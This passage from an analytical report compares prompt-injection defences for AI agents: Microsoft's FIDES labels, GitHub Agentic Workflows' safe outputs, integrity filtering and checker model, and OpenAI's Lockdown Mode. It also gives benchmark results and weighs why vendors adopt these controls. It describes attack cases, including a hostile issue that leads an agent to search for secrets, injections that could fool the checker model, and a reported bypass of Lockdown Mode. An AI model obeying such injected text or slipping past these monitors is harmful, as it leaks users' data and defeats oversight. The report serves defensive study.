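Microsoft's other example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent that has read both emails could easily mention the figures in its reply to Marco. Under the labels, the people who may read that reply are those who could read both emails:

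{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to Marco on its own.

The agent would also have to ask before replying to Priya, even to say thank you, because {Alex} doesn't include Priya either. An agent that cleared a whole inbox in one conversation would have to ask before nearly every reply. A developer could avoid this by giving each email its own conversation or by hiding the emails' contents behind variables, but both take more work than turning on a flag.

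Microsoft has also published a sample rule for an agent that posts in Teams. Before the agent posts, the software checks who is in the channel. If any members aren't permitted to read the message, it names them and asks the user whether to post. The software skips this check if everything the agent has read is trusted, because then an injection can't have caused the message. This makes deliberate sharing easy, but it would also allow an accident like the one with Marco if the company counted colleagues' emails as trusted.

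To add another MCP server, a developer has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway where developers can do this without changing the server. As a shortcut, Microsoft also suggests inferring labels from the notes that many tools already carry about what they do. Results would count as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world, and as private if it requires a login. An email tool would presumably get both labels, so the agent could do very little without asking.

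### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, which many projects use to test and publish their code automatically. A project maintainer describes a task in plain English and adds settings that specify what the agent may do. Software compiles both into an ordinary Actions workflow. The agent can be Copilot, Claude Code, Codex or one of several others.

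GitHub Agentic Workflows reached general availability on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). It had been in technical preview since February and public preview since June. GitHub offers it on its free and paid plans.

Everything in an Actions workflow normally shares the same secrets and network access. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the company designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. By default, the system works as follows:

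- The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub, behind a firewall that allows only listed domains.
- Other containers hold the keys to the AI model and connected tools and forward the agent's requests, so the agent never has the keys.
- When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it adds the action to a queue. Nothing in the queue takes effect while the agent is running.
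- Once the agent has finished, ordinary code discards any type of action the maintainer didn't allow, enforces limits on the number of actions, and removes secrets and unapproved links.
- Another model checks the queue for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
- A separate job, which does have permission to write, carries out the actions that remain.

GitHub calls this system "safe outputs". Suppose a maintainer allows comments and at most three pull requests per run. A hijacked agent could still write a misleading comment, but it couldn't delete the project's code or open a hundred pull requests. These limits apply regardless of what the agent has read, so nobody has to label its inputs.

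Queueing suits overnight jobs but would be awkward in an interactive assistant, because the agent can't send a message and respond to the result in the same run.

Keeping secrets away from the agent was also complicated, because coding agents need compilers and other tools from the host machine. GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". As a compromise, it gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

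The model that checks the queue runs by default whenever a workflow uses safe outputs. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says the system writes nothing if this check crashes, which is the right way to fail. But the checker normally uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so an injection that works on the agent might also work on the checker. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the checker has no write permissions of its own, so an attacker who got past it could get a bad comment approved but couldn't use the checker to take some other action.

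None of this is a quarantine design, because the agent that reads the issues also chooses what to put in the queue. An injection can still influence which permitted actions the agent proposes and what it writes in them.

### Filtering text by who wrote it

A second control, integrity filtering, keeps much of the untrusted text away from the agent. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes software that sits between the agent and GitHub and gives each item an integrity level based on who wrote it and whether the project has accepted it. The maintainer chooses a minimum level, and the software removes everything below it before the agent can read it.

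| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes the project has accepted into its main code |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other people who have contributed, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from everyone else |

Maintainers can also block particular users, whose content the agent never receives at any setting.

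The filter applies half of a formal model that resembles FIDES. In that model, each item and each agent has a set of integrity tags, *I*, and a set of secrecy tags, *S*. Two of its rules matter most here:

- An agent may read an item only if the item has all the integrity tags the agent requires: *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent).
- An agent may write to a destination only if the destination is cleared for all the secrets the agent may have read: *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination).

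GitHub enforces the reading rule. When GitHub Next described the system, it recorded secrecy tags but did not yet act on them.

A FIDES agent can read a stranger's issue but then loses some of its tools, whereas a GitHub agent keeps its permissions for the whole run but might never receive the issue.

By default, the filter uses the approved level on public repositories and is off on private and internal ones, according to GitHub. Leaving it off there rests on the same assumption as the MCP server's labels, that everything in a private repository comes from someone the company trusts.

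The default on public repositories hinders triage, the first use GitHub (2026) listed when it announced the public preview. Many people who report bugs have never contributed to the project, so their reports fall into the lowest level and the agent doesn't receive them. GitHub Next suggests the unapproved level for triage, but that would still exclude these people. GitHub tells maintainers to lower the setting to "none" if a triage agent needs to read everyone's issues. The filter then removes only content from blocked users, and the remaining protections are safe outputs, the firewall and the model's own resistance to prompt injection.

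Maintainers can instead let in individual issues by adding a label or, if they turn on an optional feature, a thumbs-up. These approvals resemble the endorsements in Garby and colleagues' programming language. Approving issues individually should work well on a small project, where maintainers read every issue anyway, but on a large one they would have to do much of the reading that the agent was supposed to save them. A maintainer could also approve a genuine-looking bug report without noticing the instruction inside it.

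### The same hostile issue on GitHub

Under the default settings, Microsoft's hostile issue would probably not reach an agent in Agentic Workflows, because a stranger wrote it. If the maintainer had lowered the filter for triage, the agent might follow the instruction and look for secrets. It wouldn't have the keys to its own model and tools or, by default, the repository's stored secrets. If it found a password that someone had left in a file and queued a comment containing it, the code that removes secrets might detect the password. If that code missed it, the checking model might still catch it.

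Private source code is harder to protect because it doesn't look like a password. An agent working on a public repository can read private ones if the maintainer gives the workflow a token with access to them. Levi reports in *GitLost* that researchers at Noma Security got Agentic Workflows to leak data from private repositories. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories. A secrecy rule, like the one that stops the comment in Microsoft's example, could block such a leak even if nobody noticed the attack.

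GitHub may have narrowed this gap since then. Rojas reports that the October release added enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. The enclaves are among the new isolation options, so a project that hasn't chosen them may still be exposed.

Maintainers can also weaken the defaults by giving the agent direct write permission or adding their own jobs to the workflow, neither of which safe outputs constrains. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) therefore says the protections depend on each workflow's configuration.

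### Adoption levels

| System | Control | Adoption level |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES labels, checks and quarantined model | Experimental |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels and checks for some GitHub tools | Experimental |
| GitHub MCP server | Labels on results | Experimental |
| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Labels and policies for other servers | Experimental |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Read-only agent and safe outputs | On by default |
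| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Integrity filtering on public repositories | On by default |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Integrity filtering on private repositories | Optional |

"On by default" applies only to people who have chosen to use Agentic Workflows. Rojas notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how many people have done so since the October release.

Among consumer products, Chrome comes closest to quarantine or information-flow control. Its critic is shielded from web pages, much like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but neither product shields the model that chooses the actions. A vendor could be running a fuller design without having announced it, though it would have good reason to advertise one.

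### Why developer tools came first

Microsoft and GitHub haven't explained why they started with developers, but software development suits these controls unusually well. GitHub already records who wrote each comment, how that person is connected to the project, whether a repository is private, and whether a change has been accepted. Software can turn those records into labels without interpreting any text. A shopping page has no such record of which words came from the shop and which from a customer.

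A triage agent also needs only comments, labels and perhaps a pull request to do its job, so code can list the permitted actions and count them. If the agent proposes a bad code change, a maintainer can reject it before it does any harm. A browser agent is harder to restrict this way because it mostly clicks and types, and a click can open a menu or pay a bill.

Developers can also write the rules, since maintainers already manage their projects through configuration files and would only have to add a few lines. But hardly anyone would write a rule like Microsoft's sample for Teams, a short program in a specialist policy language, for their own inbox.

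Email has some of the same advantages, since every message has a known sender and list of recipients. Microsoft's gateway already supports selected tools from its Work IQ servers, which connect agents to Outlook mail and Teams, so a workplace email agent may be the next product to get labels. Its users would need someone to write good rules for them, and a way to avoid being asked to approve nearly every reply.

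Developer tools may also have come first partly because the people who knew how to build these controls worked closely with the people who made the tools. Every system in the table comes from Microsoft or GitHub. The FIDES researchers work at Microsoft and collaborated with GitHub on the prototypes, and Rojas says Microsoft Research helped to develop Agentic Workflows.

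## What do vendors' choices reveal about the cost they expect in usefulness?

Some developer tools now use label checks, but no vendor has announced them in a consumer assistant. One possible reason is that vendors expect such controls to make their products much less useful. The most direct evidence for this is Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which OpenAI says reduces functionality. But companies can leave a control out for other reasons, and they rarely publish how many tasks it would prevent users from completing.

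### What Lockdown Mode takes away

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on 13 February for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. Personal accounts began to get it on 4 June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists its effects:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached web pages.
- Agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, stop working.
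- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- It can't download files to analyse, though users can still upload their own.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't use the network.
- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access and the power to make changes wherever these conflict with the mode's protections.

A cached page is a copy that OpenAI has already stored. Opening one sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, so an injection can't send stolen data to an attacker that way. However, search results may be old or missing, which matters to someone comparing today's flight prices.

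Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops all data theft. Check Point researchers disclosed a way around it in November 2026, after OpenAI had patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode "not necessary for most users". It recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and for times when people will trade some functionality for stricter protection. The Next Web judged in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. That seems fair, although someone who mainly asks questions about uploaded documents would lose little.

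OpenAI says it turned some features off completely because it couldn't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. Agent mode is presumably one of these. Outside communication is probably the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict in a chatbot, as Willison argues, but a browser agent needs live requests for nearly everything it does.

Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data theft. This seems right, since people at high risk would have little reason to accept the mode's loss of usefulness if the defaults protected them equally well. The mode's existence doesn't show how often such thefts succeed, and the defaults do include some checks on web addresses that could be used to send data out.

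OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels support his reading. They appear beside certain features in ChatGPT and Codex, such as the setting that gives Codex internet access, and explain what could go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features carry risks, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI offers the features as optional early access, outside the warranties it makes for finished services. It may remove a label once it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

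### Five explanations for weak adoption

Lockdown Mode limits where data can go but doesn't separate untrusted text from the model that chooses actions, so it isn't direct evidence of why so few products use quarantine designs. At least five explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The designs lose too many tasks | Vendors use them for predictable jobs but not for agents that must react to what they read |
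| Labels and policies take too much work | Adoption starts where good records already exist or an administrator can write rules |
| The designs are immature | Results vary between versions of the same design, and products arrive as previews |
| Competition rewards speed | Vendors release agents first and add protection afterwards |
| Vendors trust better models | Vendors relax limits as attack success rates fall |

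### Lost tasks

The largest reported losses come from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and all of them force the agent to change its plan along the way. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login request on a checkout page. The table gives the range across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

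| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55–58% | 4–28% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier filters tool results | 0–2% | 0–1% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks changes to the plan | 30–37% | 1–3% |
| Progent | Updates rules on tool use during the task | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | 0% | 0% |

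CaMeL's score of zero is a much heavier loss than it had on the banking tasks, but it was almost inevitable because none of the benchmark's tasks could be completed with a fixed plan. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one way for stricter designs to recover from a block. The ProtectAI classifier did nearly as badly as CaMeL, so heavy losses aren't unique to isolation.

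These results fit the lack of quarantine designs in browser agents, which constantly load pages they couldn't have planned for. They also fit Google's choice to start Chrome with simplified origin rules while it studied the friction. They fit office assistants less well, because neither Microsoft nor Google has announced a full quarantine design for its office assistant, even though Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depended on untrusted content in this way. The tasks an assistant could no longer do are probably only part of the reason.

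Running costs may influence vendors' choices. In a survey of prompt injection defences, Wang and colleagues found that 33 of 41 required extra computation. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per test run, more than three times the 28,000 used by an undefended agent. But CapLite, a lighter design for small language models, used 17,100, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and allowed no successful attacks. The high token use therefore seems to come from CaMeL's design rather than from isolation in general.

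### Labels, policies and unfinished designs

GitHub's early adoption fits the explanation about labelling work, since GitHub already records who wrote each comment. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also fits. It applies a general block to connected apps for personal accounts, but lets administrators of managed workspaces choose individual apps and actions. OpenAI advises them to allow an action that changes something only if nobody untrusted could see the result. FIDES makes much the same check automatically, using each item's permitted readers, whereas administrators have to decide in advance, without knowing what data the agent will handle.

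Researchers find policies hard to write too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL without security policies, partly because choosing them would have meant "arbitrary choices among many possibilities". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing methods usually use a language model to turn a person's wishes into formal rules, without checking the result. People's requests rarely specify which data is sensitive or which sites to trust, and the right rules can change during the task.

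Bad policies can also cause a loss of usefulness that looks like an unavoidable effect of isolation. In the AgentDyn tests, Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools to choose from. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Better rules might have rescued many of the failed tasks, but the completion rate alone doesn't separate policy mistakes from the effects of isolation itself.

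There is good evidence that the designs are immature. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the right level for enforcing rules as an open research problem, because checks on tool calls can leave gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that CaMeL's guarantee about the sequence of actions can fail when several protected agents work together. CaMeL also judges each tool call separately, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes rules that cover a whole sequence of calls.

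An isolation design can lose its benefits when it is adapted to a new kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that use a shell and found that neither measurably improved security. Progent also reduced task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable results. These findings apply only to those adaptations, and Flowsh, which Microsoft researchers built for the shell, blocked every attack in its tests. Microsoft's release of FIDES, however, is still experimental. A vendor that tried a quick adaptation in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that isolation wasn't ready.

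### Competition and confidence in models

OpenAI appears to have shipped Atlas first and hardened it later. Two months after launch, OpenAI was still finding new kinds of attack. Its Elevated Risk labels similarly let it offer a feature before it considers the safeguards complete.

But competition can't explain the whole pattern, because coding agents compete at least as fiercely as browser agents, and several have sandboxes on by default. Competition probably magnifies the other drawbacks, since a company with close rivals has more reason to postpone a control that makes its agent fail tasks or takes months to build. If competition is only delaying these controls, browser agents should gain stronger isolation as the market stabilizes.

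Vendors may have loosened some limits because they are confident in better models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. It also says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely. In December 2025, OpenAI was "optimistic" that finding attacks and responding quickly would reduce the risk over time, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also plans to remove Elevated Risk labels as safeguards improve, which suggests that it expects some warnings to be temporary.

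But neither company relies on its models alone. Anthropic kept Cowork's virtual machine, and OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June 2026, after months of further training against attacks. A company that expected training to solve the problem soon would have had less reason to do that.

The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. Lost tasks and the difficulty of writing policies seem to matter most for browser agents, while immaturity better explains why vendors have waited with office assistants, whose work is more predictable. The public record isn't enough to separate the explanations cleanly, because a missing feature looks the same whatever the reason for omitting it.

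### When isolation makes an agent more useful

Isolation can also let an agent do more by itself. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that earlier studies made label tracking look worse than it is. Those studies compared the tasks a protected agent finished without any approvals with those finished by an unprotected agent that could act freely. But in a product that relies on human approval for security, someone would have to approve each consequential action the unprotected agent took.

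The paper, also from Microsoft, therefore measures the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than *k* approvals:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

With *k* = 0 and OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. Adding label checks raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. A new design called Prudentia, which tells the model about the labels and rules so it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

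Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. This is riskier if the email contains an injection the user hasn't noticed, because the agent will treat everything in it as trusted.

Kim and colleagues found an even larger reduction in approvals when they tested Flowsh on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. An agent in a permissive sandbox needed 9.7 approvals per completed task if someone had to review every call the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe. Flowsh needed 0.4, but it completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.5% for the permissive sandbox.

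These gains hold only if the alternative is an agent that keeps asking for permission. Many people turn permission checks off or leave them to a classifier. With nobody approving requests, the permissive agent went ahead anyway and completed 77.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, while Flowsh completed 61.8%. Isolation therefore makes an agent more useful to someone who reads every request, but less useful to someone who would not have read them.

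### Why a missing control doesn't reveal its cost

A vendor's decision shows what it expected to gain or lose in a competitive market. Suppose *U* is the business a company expects to lose because a control makes its product less useful, *E* is the cost of building and maintaining the control, and *B* is the benefit the company expects from preventing attacks. If it acts only in its own interest and leaves the control out, outsiders can infer only that

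*U* + *E* > *B*.

*U* could still be small. Users bear much of the harm when an agent leaks their data, so *B* may be small for the company even if it is large for society. A company might not want a control that made one task in a hundred fail if it expected the control to prevent one theft in a million tasks. *U* also depends on rivals, because users are more likely to leave over a restriction if a competing product doesn't have it.

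OpenAI's statement that most people don't need Lockdown Mode is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that the mode would make the product too much less useful for most people, or that attackers are unlikely to target them. The mode also switches off many features together, so the fact that it's optional doesn't show how much any one restriction reduces usefulness. Users might hardly miss images, for example, but refuse to give up live browsing.

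Vendors could settle much of this by publishing task completion with and without each control, but they rarely do. OpenAI, for example, gives no completion rates in its announcement of Lockdown Mode or on its help page. A useful test would need to report:

- **Completion under equal conditions.** Both versions should use the same model, tasks and number of allowed approvals.
- **Results by type of task.** By the AgentDyn researchers' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need the agent to revise its plan. A design that failed only on such tasks would lose about 6% of AgentDojo and 100% of AgentDyn. The vendor would have to say how common they are in real use.
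- **Attacks that adapt to the defence.** Letting the attacker dictate the model's output, as in the Flowsh tests, separates the control's protection from the model's own resistance.
- **Human effort and mistakes.** This includes how many requests people receive, how many attacks they approve, and how long someone spends writing labels and policies. Kim and colleagues set the file labels to suit each office task, so their results don't include the cost of getting labels wrong.
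- **Wrongly blocked content, delay and computing cost.** *The Price of Safety* (2026) found that no earlier study of defences for agents' memories had reported lost accuracy, extra tokens and wrongly quarantined items together. It also cites an AgentDojo test in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's task completion from 69.0% to 41.5% without any attack.

OpenAI may already have data on which Lockdown Mode restrictions get in users' way, because users can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI could measure the share of chats in which they do so and look at what they ask for next. But these users chose the mode and probably value security more than most, so OpenAI would need to test individual restrictions on a random sample of ordinary users to learn how much each one would reduce the product's usefulness for everyone else.
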